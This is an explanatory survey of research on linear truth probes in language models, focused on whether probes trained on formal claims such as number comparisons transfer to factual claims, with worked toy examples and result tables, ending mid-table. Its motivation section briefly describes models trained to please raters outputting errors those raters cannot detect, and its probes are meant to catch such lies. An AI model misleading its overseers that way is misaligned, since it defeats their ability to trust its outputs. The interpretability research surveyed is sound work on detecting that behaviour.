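# Do truth probes trained on formal claims work on factual claims?

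## What truth probes are, and why transfer from formal to factual claims matters

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to predict whether a statement is true or whether the model's answer is right. Researchers train it on claims whose truth they already know, then try it on others. A calculation, proof or program run settles a formal claim, such as "37 + 15 = 52", while the truth of a factual claim, such as "Paris is in France", depends on the state of the world. Since 2022, several studies have produced evidence, some of it indirect, on whether probes trained on formal claims also work on factual ones. This matters because computers can label millions of formal claims, but there are many factual claims that nobody can label reliably.

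### From a sentence to a score

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and predicts the next one. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, the activation vector, which it revises in a series of steps called layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta with about eight billion parameters, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Researchers call the vector that passes from layer to layer the residual stream. A probe takes one vector as input, from one layer and usually from one token.

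Most studies take the probe's input from the statement's last token, often the full stop. Each position in these models draws only on the text up to that point, so only the last position can hold information about the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for direct evidence of which positions matter in Meta's Llama 2 models. They ran a prompt that placed Chicago in Canada and left the model to complete "This statement is:". Then they reran it, swapping in single activations from the same prompt about Toronto. The output moved from FALSE towards TRUE when they swapped activations at three places: the city's name, the statement's last word and full stop, and the very end of the prompt. They took their probe's input from the second of these.

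The simplest linear probe needs no optimisation. Average the activations of the true claims, average those of the false claims, and subtract:

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = \theta \cdot x$$

Here $\mu^{+}$ and $\mu^{-}$ are the two averages, $x$ is the activation of a new claim, and $\theta$ is the truth direction. This is the difference-of-means probe, which Marks and Tegmark call a mass-mean probe. It labels a claim true when the score passes a cutoff. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) puts the cutoff halfway between the average scores of the two groups.

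Logistic regression learns its direction by trial and correction instead. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, subtract the average training activation from each $x$ to get $\tilde{x}$, and fit

$$p(\text{true} \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot \tilde{x}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any score into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ to reduce a penalty that grows as the probe gives less probability to the correct label.

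An invented model with only two numbers per activation shows both methods at work.

| Claim | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 37 + 15 = 52 (true) | (3, 1) | 11 |
| 20 + 6 = 26 (true) | (5, 3) | 21 |
| 37 + 15 = 49 (false) | (1, 1) | 5 |
| 20 + 6 = 31 (false) | (1, −1) | 1 |

The true claims average (4, 2) and the false ones (1, 0), so $\theta$ is the difference, (3, 2). The first claim scores 3 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 11. The true claims have an average score of 16 and the false ones 3, so the cutoff is the midpoint, 9.5, and the probe classifies all four claims correctly.

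Logistic regression starts in the same direction. If $w$ begins at zero, every claim gets probability 0.5, and the first step of plain gradient descent moves $w$ exactly along (3, 2). After that, claims that the probe already gets right by a wide margin have little effect on $w$. The true claim nearest the boundary, (3, 1), has the most effect, and $w$ turns towards (1, 0), which gives the second number no weight. Marks and Tegmark count this as a weakness because, on data that a flat boundary can separate, logistic regression moves towards the boundary with the widest margin, and its direction need not be the one along which the model stores truth.

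Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it is 1 for parallel directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine between (3, 2) and (1, 0) is 0.83. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero, so a small value can still be far from chance. A probe can also work on the other claims despite a low cosine, because activations hardly vary along most of those dimensions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses Mahalanobis cosine similarity, a variant that gives such dimensions little weight.

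### Good ranking, wrong cutoff

Accuracy is the share of claims on the correct side of the cutoff. Most studies report AUROC, which needs no cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so a perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means that false claims almost always score higher than true ones, so the direction separates them but has the wrong sign.

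AUROC and accuracy can disagree when a probe is applied to new claims. Suppose the probe above is given two true facts with activations (1, 1) and (2, 1), and two false ones with (−1, 0) and (0, 0). Their scores are 5, 8, −3 and 0. Both true facts outrank both false ones, so AUROC is a perfect 1. But all four scores fall below the cutoff of 9.5, so the probe labels every claim false and its accuracy is 50 per cent. No single cutoff classifies both the sums and the facts correctly, because the true fact scoring 5 ties with the false sum "37 + 15 = 49". *The curious case of the test set AUROC* (2023) makes the general point that two sets of outputs can have the same AUROC but very different distributions, and therefore different best cutoffs.

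Mishra and colleagues found this in real models. They took 500 medical exam questions, paired each with a right and a wrong answer, and had another model rewrite every pair in four styles, from textbook prose to clinical shorthand. They fitted probes on the textbook versions in four models of two to eight billion parameters. The mean AUROC was 0.775 on unseen textbook items and only about 0.10 lower in the other styles. But for one of the models, the best cutoff on a scale from 0 to 1 ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style. Rescaling the scores reduced the average gap between the probes' predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies from 0.34 to 0.135. However, the rescaling used labelled examples, which a user doesn't have for claims that nobody can check.

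Another repair, which needs no labels, is to subtract the new claims' own average before scoring them. This works perfectly in the invented example, but it assumes that about half of the new claims are true. If the set held only the two true facts, their average score would be 6.5 and the fact at 5 would be labelled false. Marks and Tegmark centre their data and leave out the cutoff term because they want to find directions, and they note in an earlier version of the paper that other settings would call for an adjustable cutoff. A high transfer AUROC therefore shows that a direction carries over, but not that anyone could use the probe to label single claims.

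A probe's raw score also needs a baseline. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes comparing every probe score with a floor, the score achievable from simple properties of the input. Garg reanalysed four well-known probing studies, including one on truth, and found that the text alone largely explains some of their claimed results, while others hold up.

### Formal and factual claims

Clear cases of formal and factual claims are easy to tell apart. Poulis and colleagues generate sums with whole numbers below 100 and make the false ones by shifting the correct result by up to 10 in either direction, so nobody has to check whether each sum is true. Their factual claims are about which country a city is in, which somebody had to look up first.

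Published papers do not always separate formal from factual claims in this way. Marks and Tegmark call every plain declarative statement they test "factual", including "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four", which is a formal claim in the sense used here. Ying and colleagues use finer categories. Their logical truths, such as the inference from "A implies B" and "B implies C" to "A implies C", are formal, and their empirical truths, such as the boiling point of water at sea level, are factual. Their definitional truths, such as "A triangle has three sides", fall in between, because they follow from what a word means, and that meaning is a convention a model has to learn from text.

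Unit conversions are mixed in the same way. "Five miles is 8.04672 kilometres" is pure multiplication once the length of a mile is given, but that length is a convention to remember. "Water boils at 212 °F at sea level" adds a fact about water. Claims about programs can also be formal or factual. What a function returns for a given input follows from the rules of the programming language, so a claim about it is formal. Whether the program finishes within two seconds on a particular laptop depends on the laptop. A machine can settle that claim too, by running the program, so a claim isn't formal just because it is easy to label. City locations can also be labelled easily from databases, but only where someone has already recorded the answer.

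Moving a probe from formal to factual claims also changes the claims' wording, length and subject, and how the false ones were produced. Any of these changes can make a probe fail. When Mishra and colleagues moved their probe from one medical exam collection to another, AUROC dropped by 0.21 on average, to between 0.52 and 0.60, although both collections consist of factual claims about medicine. Changing the medical specialty within one collection lowered AUROC by only 0.03, and rewriting the second collection's questions in the style of the first recovered none of the drop. By elimination, they suspect the drop came from how the second collection's wrong answers were written. So a formal probe's failure on one factual dataset does not establish a divide between formal and factual truth. The fair comparison is with how well factual probes transfer between factual datasets.

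### Statement truth and answer correctness

In some studies, researchers give the model a finished statement and probe for whether it is true. In others, they ask the model a question and probe for whether its own answer is right. In the first design, researchers write both the true and false statements, such as "37 + 15 = 52" and "37 + 15 = 49". In the second, they grade the model's answers, so the same question can be labeled right for one model and wrong for another.

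The difference between answer correctness and the truth of a statement affects what a probe can learn. A model's wrong answers cluster on questions it finds hard, so an answer-correctness probe can do well by detecting difficulty or hesitation. A balanced set of written statements makes this much harder, because each question can appear once with a true ending and once with a false one. Marks and Tegmark explicitly distinguish the two, and hold that "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value. They also exclude cases where a model gives a wrong answer because the user requested one, such as saying that Paris is in Egypt.

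The difference between statement truth and answer correctness helps explain some apparent contradictions in the literature. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports a direction that separates true from false across many topics and sentence types. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports that directions for different tasks are nearly orthogonal. Both findings can be right because the earlier paper measures statement truth and the later one measures answer correctness.

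### Why labels from machines

The practical reason for truth probes is that training may lead a model to output false statements. Burns, Ye and colleagues point out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a model trained to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, and that a model trained to please human raters may output errors the raters cannot detect. If the model's activations still separate true statements from false ones, a probe could tell them apart.

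Burns and colleagues tried to find the truth signal without labels, using the consistency that true beliefs should have. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, a Google DeepMind paper, proves that arbitrary features can satisfy the same consistency condition, and reports experiments in which label-free methods pick out some other prominent feature. Trusted labels remove that particular ambiguity, but people can supply them mainly for easy facts, where truth coincides with common belief. Marks and Tegmark concede that they cannot distinguish the two using their simple statements.

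Formal claims offer a way around this. A computer can check the product of two twenty-digit numbers, or a proof too long for any mathematician to follow, and there is no common belief about either that a probe could learn to detect instead of truth. A researcher could train a probe on such claims and then apply it to, say, a disputed claim about a drug's effects. Even for formal claims, a probe may find nothing in the model's activations if the model cannot work out the answer itself. The plan also depends on the probe transferring to factual claims, and there are three possibilities for how the model represents truth across the two kinds of claim.

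A language model may hold one truth signal that covers both formal and factual claims. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) explains how training on prediction alone could produce such a signal. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, so a model that registers whether the text so far is accurate can better predict what follows. The paper's one-layer toy model first memorised individual facts and only later came to separate true from false linearly. If real models extend this to arithmetic, a probe trained on formal claims should rank factual claims nearly as well as a probe trained on facts. That result would support a shared truth signal only if it did not come from a surface feature that both datasets share.

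A model may instead hold separate truth signals for formal and factual claims. Checking a sum and recalling where a city lies are different operations, and the model could represent their results along unrelated directions. A probe trained on formal claims would then score near 0.5 on factual ones, no matter how well it did on sums.

A model may have both a general truth direction and directions specific to each kind of claim, as Ying and colleagues argue. A probe trained on one kind of claim would then learn a mixture of the two, and how well it transferred would depend on the mixture. It could transfer poorly even if a general direction exists, because its training set failed to isolate that direction. The obvious next test is to train a probe on formal and factual claims together, but it could succeed even if the two kinds share no truth direction. For example, if formal truth changed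 only the first number of an activation and factual truth only the second, the direction (1, 1) would separate true from false claims perfectly for both kinds. A joint probe gives evidence of a general signal when it also works on a kind of claim that was absent from its training.

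## 2022 to 2024: the first probes, and transfer from number comparisons to facts

The researchers who trained the first truth probes mainly wanted to know whether a model's activations separate true statements from false ones at all. They also checked whether their probes transferred, but nearly always from one kind of factual claim to another. Marks and Tegmark tested transfer from formal to factual claims more directly, by training probes on sentences such as "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four" and trying them on Spanish vocabulary.

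### Early probes and their transfer tests

Burns and colleagues worked without labels. They took questions with two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive, and wrote each one out twice, ending in "Yes" the first time and "No" the second. One version in each pair is true and the other false, and this alone gives a probe something to train on. Their method, contrast-consistent search, first normalises the activations of the "Yes" versions and the "No" versions separately, so that the probe cannot succeed by detecting the final word. It then looks for a direction that gives the two versions probabilities adding up to 1. If $x^{+}$ is the "Yes" version and $x^{-}$ the "No" version, the penalty for one pair is

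$$\left[p(x^{+}) - \left(1 - p(x^{-})\right)\right]^2 + \min\left(p(x^{+}),\, p(x^{-})\right)^2$$

The first term is zero for a probe that gives 0.5 to everything, since 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 1. The second term is 0.25 per pair for that probe, but only 0.01 for a probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1. Swapping true and false doesn't change the penalty for a consistent pair, so even after a perfect result, someone still has to find out which end of the direction means "true".

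Burns and colleagues used no arithmetic questions. Marks and Tegmark describe the transfer results in these early papers as mixed, and note that the label-free probes did worse on autoregressive models, which predict each token from the text before it. Llama and most current chat models are autoregressive.

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It’s Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell trained a more flexible classifier on labelled statements. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), which reimplements the classifier, describes it as a small neural network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units that takes the activation of the statement's last token as input. Such a network can draw a curved boundary between true and false, so its success doesn't show that a single truth direction exists. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on several topics and tested it on a held-out topic. On average, it labelled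 71 to 83 per cent of the test sentences correctly, depending on the language model.

The six topics were cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and general science. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) lists sizes for them that total 6,084 sentences, about half of them true. All six topics consist of factual claims, so the 71 to 83 per cent measures transfer from some factual topics to others.

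One early experiment tested transfer in the opposite direction, from facts to mathematics. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes a predictor called P(IK), for the probability that "I know", which estimates from a question alone how likely the model is to answer correctly. The researchers trained it on trivia questions and then tested it on arithmetic, school mathematics problems, Python programming and completing passages of text.

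The trivia-trained predictor reached an AUROC of 0.928 on arithmetic, higher than its 0.864 on trivia. A predictor trained on trivia, arithmetic, code and text completion together reached 0.987. The trivia-trained predictor ranked sums well but gave them poor probabilities, with an error score of 0.194 compared with 0.042 for the jointly trained predictor (lower is better).

The predictor transfers well, but it predicts answer correctness, and question difficulty alone may explain the transfer. It is given only the question, and hard sums are probably easier to spot than hard trivia questions because they have longer numbers.

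Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found a more damaging failure. According to Marks and Tegmark, they found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes did not generalise to statements containing "not". A probe trained on sentences like "The city of Lima is in Peru" could learn to label a sentence true whenever its city and country belong together. That rule works on every sentence of this form, but it wrongly labels "The city of Lima is not in Peru" true and "The city of Lima is not in Japan" false. The finding suggested that probes might be detecting surface features. *Truth is Universal* later accounted for negation with two directions instead of one.

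### The statements in The Geometry of Truth

Marks and Tegmark responded with datasets of short, plain statements that they expected the models to handle easily. They generated the statements from templates, so little besides truth varied within each dataset.

| Dataset | Example | Statements | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| cities | The city of Zagreb is in Japan. | 1,496 | factual |
| neg_cities | The city of Zagreb is not in Japan. | 1,496 | factual |
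| sp_en_trans | The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'. | 354 | factual |
| neg_sp_en_trans | The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'. | 354 | factual |
| larger_than | Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four. | 1,980 | formal |
| smaller_than | Eighty-one is smaller than fifty-four. | 1,980 | formal |
| cities_cities_conj | It is the case both that [one city claim] and that [another]. | 1,500 | factual |
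| cities_cities_disj | It is the case either that [one city claim] or that [another]. | 1,500 | factual |

They took some care to remove easy cues. In the city statements, each country appears in false sentences about as often as in true ones, so a sentence ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other. Marks, who speaks Spanish, manually deleted words that have several acceptable translations. Each half of a conjunction is true with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71, independently of the other half, so the whole conjunction is true half the time.

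The number statements use the words for fifty-one to ninety-nine, without multiples of ten. These 45 numbers form 45 × 44 = 1,980 ordered pairs. Each dataset has one statement for every pair, so exactly half are true. The two datasets contain the same pairs with opposite labels. Marks and Tegmark left out small numbers because their first model represented the gap between one and ten as much larger than the gap between fifty and sixty, and differences in size would have dominated their plots.

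They also tested on three messier collections from other researchers: 1,200 of Azaria and Mitchell's claims about companies, 4,450 claims generated by a language model and labelled by people, and 31,960 claims from a dataset of factual associations. Some of these claims are ambiguous, such as the claim that tomatoes are not actually a vegetable, which is labelled true.

### Opposite directions in a smaller model, one direction in a larger

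The swapping experiment with Chicago and Toronto had pointed to the activations at the statement's last word and full stop. Marks and Tegmark repeated it with a translation prompt and in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the two smaller models, the full stop carried information about the whole statement for both prompts. In the 70B model, it did so for the city prompt but not for the translation prompt, so the best place to take a probe's input from may depend on the model and the sentence.

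They then plotted the full-stop activations with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which points vary most. In each of the template datasets, true and false statements formed separate groups along the top two directions. In their first model, the original LLaMA-13B, removing those top directions left almost no linear information about truth.

The direction from false to true statements was not always the same across datasets. In the 13B model, the direction for larger_than was almost exactly opposite to the one for smaller_than. In the 70B model, true and false statements separated along a common direction in both datasets. A similar change occurred across the layers of Llama-2-13B, where the directions for cities and their negations were opposite in the early layers, then perpendicular, and finally aligned.

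Marks and Tegmark considered three explanations. A model might have no truth direction, only directions for features such as number size or the association between a city and its country, which happen to correlate with truth in one dataset. It might store the truth of comparisons, negations and plain facts along separate directions. Or it might have one truth direction along with other features that correlate positively with truth in one dataset and negatively in another. They favour the last explanation, which they call misalignment from correlational inconsistency.

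For the number statements, an obvious candidate for the other feature is whether the first number is bigger. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) gives independent evidence that models represent this. It reports that a linear classifier on the activations of small language models can tell which of two numbers in a question is bigger, even when the numbers are too close to rank by estimating each one's size separately. When the researchers asked the same models directly which of two numbers in different notations was larger, the models were right only 50 to 70 per cent of the time, little better than guessing.

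### How a second feature can reverse a probe

Suppose an activation has two features. The first is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second is 3 if the statement names the larger number first, −3 if it names the smaller number first, and 0 if it compares no numbers. In larger_than, a true statement names the larger number first, so true statements are at (1, 3) and false ones at (−1, −3). The difference-of-means direction is (2, 6). In smaller_than, a true statement names the smaller number first, so true statements are at (1, −3) and false ones at (−1, 3).

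| Statement | Activation | Score after training on larger_than | Score after training on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 is larger than 54 (true) | (1, 3) | 20 | 2 |
| 54 is larger than 81 (false) | (−1, −3) | −20 | −2 |
| 54 is smaller than 81 (true) | (1, −3) | −16 | 2 |
| 81 is smaller than 54 (false) | (−1, 3) | 16 | −2 |
| 'carne' means 'meat' (true) | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| 'fruta' means 'goat' (false) | (−1, 0) | −2 | −2 |

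The probe trained on larger_than gets every smaller_than statement wrong, with an AUROC of 0. Training on both datasets fixes this because the average true statement is then (1, 0) and the average false one is (−1, 0). The second feature cancels, and the direction becomes (2, 0).

In the table, both probes order the translations correctly, but in a real model activations also vary for reasons unrelated to truth. If we add independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each of the two numbers, the scores of true and false translations still differ by 4 on average. The larger_than probe also picks up noise from the second feature, so the noise in its score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2^2 + 6^2} \approx 6.3$, and its AUROC on translations is about 0.67. For the jointly trained probe, the standard deviation is 2 and the AUROC is about 0.92. So adding smaller_than to the training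 data can improve a probe on Spanish vocabulary, even though smaller_than has nothing to do with Spanish.

The cancellation depends on the balance between the two datasets. If a fraction $f$ of the training statements come from larger_than, the difference-of-means direction is $(2,\ 6(2f-1))$. A true smaller_than statement then scores $2 - 18(2f-1)$, which is positive only if $f$ is below about 0.56. With three quarters of the data from larger_than, the probe still gets smaller_than backwards. Marks and Tegmark's two number datasets are the same size, so $f$ is 0.5 and the condition holds. Logistic regression is less sensitive to the balance, because without noise the widest margin between true and false statements lies along (1, 0) whatever the proportions.

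The same example covers the change between the 13B and 70B models. Let the truth feature have size $a$ and the comparison feature size $b$. The directions for the two datasets are $(2a, 2b)$ and $(2a, -2b)$, and their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{a^2 - b^2}{a^2 + b^2}$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 3$ this is −0.8, close to opposite. With equal sizes it is 0, and with $a = 3$ and $b = 1$ it is 0.8. If a larger model or a later layer represents truth more strongly relative to the other feature, the two directions will change from opposite to perpendicular to aligned. Marks and Tegmark saw that sequence across the layers of Llama-2-13B for statements about cities and their negations. They interpreted it in much the same way, suggesting that early layers compute something like close association and later layers make a more abstract concept more prominent.

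The argument explains how probes could fail to transfer in a model with one truth direction, but it doesn't prove that the model has one. The two number datasets would also have opposite directions in a model with no truth feature ($a = 0$). Those directions would cancel in joint training, so the jointly trained probe would be useless on both numbers and translations, which an experiment can check.

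### From numbers to Spanish words

Marks and Tegmark trained each probe on a random 80 per cent of its dataset and tested it on every other full dataset. They compared difference-of-means probes, logistic regression and contrast-consistent search. For contrast-consistent search, they paired larger_than statements with the matching smaller_than statements, since exactly one of each pair is true.

In Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B, probes trained on the two number datasets together classified more than 95 per cent of the 354 translations correctly with each of the three training methods. In the original LLaMA-13B, probes trained on number comparisons classified at least 92 per cent correctly. These accuracies depend on centring the translations' activations on their own average.

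The result rules out a model in which $a = 0$ and number statements share nothing with the rest. The test sentences also looked very different from the training data. In LLaMA-13B, a probe trained on larger_than alone did poorly on smaller_than, whose sentences differ by one word. So similar wording does not predict transfer in these experiments.

Training on both larger_than and smaller_than, rather than larger_than alone, raised average accuracy on the other datasets, consistent with the noise calculation. Adding negated cities to cities also raised it, but most of that gain was on negated translations, so it may only reflect training on sentences containing "not". The number datasets are cleaner evidence for the two-feature account because neither resembles the test sentences.

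Probes also transferred better in larger models. Marks and Tegmark point out that this isn't automatic, because a larger model may be better at telling true from false without its probes working any better on new kinds of claim. They interpret the result to mean that larger models represent more general concepts linearly. The difference-of-means probe did worse than the other two methods in the 7B model, but about as well as them in the larger models.

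They also compared the probes with asking the model directly. They gave it several labelled statements from a dataset, followed by a new one, and took its prediction of "TRUE" or "FALSE" as the answer. This did surprisingly badly, even with the cutoff set so that the model called half of the statements true, which is some evidence that the probes use information that the model's answers don't reliably reflect.

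### Could the probes be detecting likely text?

True sentences are often more probable than false ones, so a probe might only be detecting whether a sentence ends as expected. To test this, Marks and Tegmark built a dataset with no true or false statements. They had LLaMA-13B generate 10,000 pieces of text of up to 100 tokens and ended each piece with either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely. They trained the same kinds of probe to tell the two endings apart.

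These probes were accurate on the translations, where truth and text probability have a correlation of 0.95. A probe that detects either one will therefore appear to detect the other. On datasets where probable sentences tend to be false, the probes did worse than guessing. Marks reports that the correlation is −0.63 for the negated cities set and −0.89 for the negated translations set.

The number statements are useful for this control because their truth is roughly uncorrelated with their text probability. "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four" is not noticeably more likely as text than its reverse. A difference-of-means probe trained on such data is unlikely to pick up text probability, because its average is about the same for true and false statements and cancels when the means are subtracted, as the comparison feature does in the joint training set. Learning text probability from the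 training data therefore can't explain the accuracy of number-trained probes on translations. That explanation is harder to rule out for probes trained on plain city statements.

### Using the directions to change the model's answers

Classification accuracy shows that a direction carries information about truth, but the model might not use that direction. Marks and Tegmark tested this by editing activations. They gave the model a prompt with two labelled translations, then a new one, followed by "This statement is:". If the new translation was false, they added the probe's direction to the activations at its last word and full stop, and measured how far the model moved towards "TRUE". If it was true, they subtracted the direction and measured the movement towards "FALSE". They scaled each direction so that adding it raises the probe's score for the average false training statement to its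 score for the average true one.

The normalised indirect effect is based on the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". Suppose this gap averages 0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones, and that adding the direction raises the average for false statements to 0.3. The effect is (0.3 + 0.8) / (0.8 + 0.8), or about 0.69. A value of 0 means the edit did not change the average gap for false statements, and 1 means it raised that gap to the average for true statements. The test statements were all translations, a kind of claim absent from the training data of the number-trained directions.

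| Training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| larger_than | difference of means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| larger_than | logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| larger_than and smaller_than | difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| larger_than and smaller_than | logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
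| larger_than and smaller_than | contrast-consistent search | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| cities and neg_cities | difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| likely text | difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| likely text | logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

In the 70B model, every direction trained on number comparisons could make the model reject true translations as strongly as it rejects false ones. The values, from 0.96 to 1.03, are as high as those of the directions trained on cities. This is the paper's best causal evidence that number comparisons and vocabulary share something.

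A probe can evidently be accurate along a direction that the model hardly uses. At 13B, the three methods classify translations about equally well, but their directions have very different effects. After training on both number datasets, the difference-of-means direction has an effect of 0.26 on false statements, compared with 0.07 for the logistic regression direction.

The likely-text control also did better than expected of a control. At 13B, the difference-of-means direction from likely text moved false translations towards "TRUE" by 0.70, against 0.71 for the direction from larger_than, and at 70B by 0.68 against 0.67. Making a model accept a false translation therefore doesn't distinguish a truth direction from a likelihood direction. The reverse test, making the model reject a true translation, does distinguish them at least at 70B, where likely text scores 0.27 and larger_than 1.01.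 Marks and Tegmark suggest that the 0.95 correlation on translations may explain why the control works so well, but they list the question as open.

At 13B, training the probe on smaller_than as well as larger_than made it more accurate on translations but lowered the difference-of-means effect for false statements from 0.71 to 0.26. The drop is surprising because, in the two-feature example, adding (2, 6) or (2, 0) to a false translation changes its truth feature by the same amount, so the two edits should work about equally well.

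The truth component in the 13B model's number statements may be small, and much of the larger_than direction's effect may come from the part that joint training cancels. That part would have to represent something broader than which of two numbers is bigger, since that alone should not affect whether the model accepts that "carne" means "meat". Marks and Tegmark say only that the effect of training on opposites needs more study. At 70B, where the two number datasets already separate in the same direction, joint training changed almost nothing (0.67 against 0.66).

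### How much two-digit comparisons can stand for

Each number dataset has 1,980 statements but only 990 pairs of numbers, each appearing in both orders. In 810 of those pairs, or 82 per cent, the numbers have different tens digits, so the tens words alone, such as "eighty" and "fifty", settle the comparison. None of the statements requires an intermediate result. A model could also learn the order of two-digit numbers from text, much as it learns which country a city is in.

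Number comparisons are a limited guide to formal claims such as products of long numbers. A model has to compute a product to judge it, and the resulting activations could be quite different from those at the end of "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four". Poulis and colleagues moved on to sums in 2026.

The factual side of the main test is also narrow, with 354 short translation sentences from a single template. A likelihood probe does well on them too. Marks and Tegmark used only Llama-family models, and they acknowledge that other models might behave differently.

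Marks was more cautious about the number datasets than the 95 per cent figure suggests. In an online discussion of another researcher's replication, he wrote that in Llama-2-13B he had generally seen better transfer between datasets of recalled facts, such as cities and translations, than with larger_than. He offered this as an impression, and it is compatible with the paper's results, since a number-trained probe can do well on translations while a city-trained probe does less well on numbers. The two-feature example produces this asymmetry. A direction trained on cities might include much of the feature "city and country belong together", which is irrelevant to numbers, whereas training on both number datasets removes the main confound in the number data.

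In the same discussion, Marks suggested that models of intermediate size may represent concepts narrower than truth, such as accurate recall of a fact or close association between two things, which would separate true from false on many datasets but fail on others. He thought that the conjunctions, which transferred surprisingly well in the replication, might help narrow a probe to truth rather than "correct statement of factual recall". If the 13B model recalls the order of two-digit numbers as it recalls other facts, a recall direction could explain the transfer from numbers to Spanish words. Only formal claims that the model has to calculate could distinguish that explanation from a truth direction shared by formal and factual claims.

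## 2024: a shared truth subspace, and probes trained on many datasets

In 2024, several researchers argued that language models use one truth signal for many kinds of claim, and they tested probes on more varied data than before. Their data was mostly factual claims, with only a small share of formal ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler made the most precise of these arguments in *Truth is Universal*. They used two directions in the activations to explain Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that probes trained on plain statements fail on statements with "not".

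### One direction for truth and one that flips with negation

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler collected true and false statements on six topics: city locations, Spanish vocabulary, symbols of chemical elements, classes of animals, inventors' home countries and assorted scientific facts. They added a negated version of each dataset. They then approximated the activation at each statement's last token as

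$$\hat{a}_{ij} = \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\, t_G + \tau_{ij}\, p_i\, t_P$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average activation of dataset $i$, and $\tau_{ij}$ is 1 if statement $j$ is true and −1 if it is false. The polarity $p_i$ is 1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true for both plain and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ points from false to true for plain statements and from true to false for negated ones.

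They fitted the two vectors by least squares, choosing the $t_G$ and $t_P$ that minimise the total squared distance between the real activations and the approximations. Each dataset contributed the same number of statements. If half of each dataset is true, the solution is simple. Let $d_A$ be the average activation of true statements minus that of false ones in the plain datasets, and $d_N$ the same difference in the negated datasets. Then

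$$t_G = \frac{d_A + d_N}{4}, \qquad t_P = \frac{d_A - d_N}{4}$$

So $t_G$ has the same direction as a difference-of-means probe trained on plain and negated statements together. The sum cancels whatever changes sign when a statement is negated, just as training on both larger_than and smaller_than cancels the feature that represents which number is bigger.

The two-feature example for the number datasets also applies here, with $t_G$ and $t_P$ as the two features. When they are perpendicular, a probe trained only on plain statements gives a true negated statement a score proportional to $|t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$. The probe therefore transfers to negated statements only if $t_G$ is the longer vector. If the two are equally long, it performs at chance on negated statements, and if $t_P$ is longer, it labels the true ones false and the false ones true.

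Most of the results come from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where the activations for true and false statements differ most relative to the spread within each group. Bürger and colleagues fitted the directions on five topics and tested them on the sixth. AUROC along $t_G$ was close to 1 for both plain and negated statements. AUROC along $t_P$ was close to 1 for plain statements and close to 0 for negated ones, as the equation predicts.

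To count the dimensions, they centred each dataset, averaged the activations for true and false statements separately, and ran principal component analysis on the averages. With plain statements only, the first component explained about 60 per cent of the variance. With negated statements added, the first two components together explained more than 60 per cent, and had cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.97 with $t_G$ and $t_P$ respectively. Adding conjunctions ("and"), disjunctions ("or") and German translations produced no sizeable third component.

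That still leaves up to 40 per cent of the variance unexplained, even after averaging had removed most of the variation unrelated to truth. When Bürger and colleagues removed $t_G$ and $t_P$ from the training activations, a linear probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. After they added conjunctions to its training data, it worked on conjunctions and disjunctions about other topics. Llama-3-8B-Instruct therefore has truth-related directions beyond the first two, some tied to a topic and some shared by compound sentences, and these account for some of the unexplained variance. Bürger and colleagues claim only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions.

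### Transfer to new topics, sentence types and lies

They used these findings to build a classifier from two directions, $t_G$ and one that separates plain from negated statements whether or not they are true. Logistic regression on a statement's scores along these two directions sets the cutoff, which can shift between plain and negated statements. They compared this classifier with the three usual kinds of probe, all trained on plain and negated English statements.

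| Probe | Accuracy on an unseen topic (%) | Accuracy on clear lies and truthful replies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-score classifier | 93.9 ± 0.2 | 93.8 ± 1.5 |
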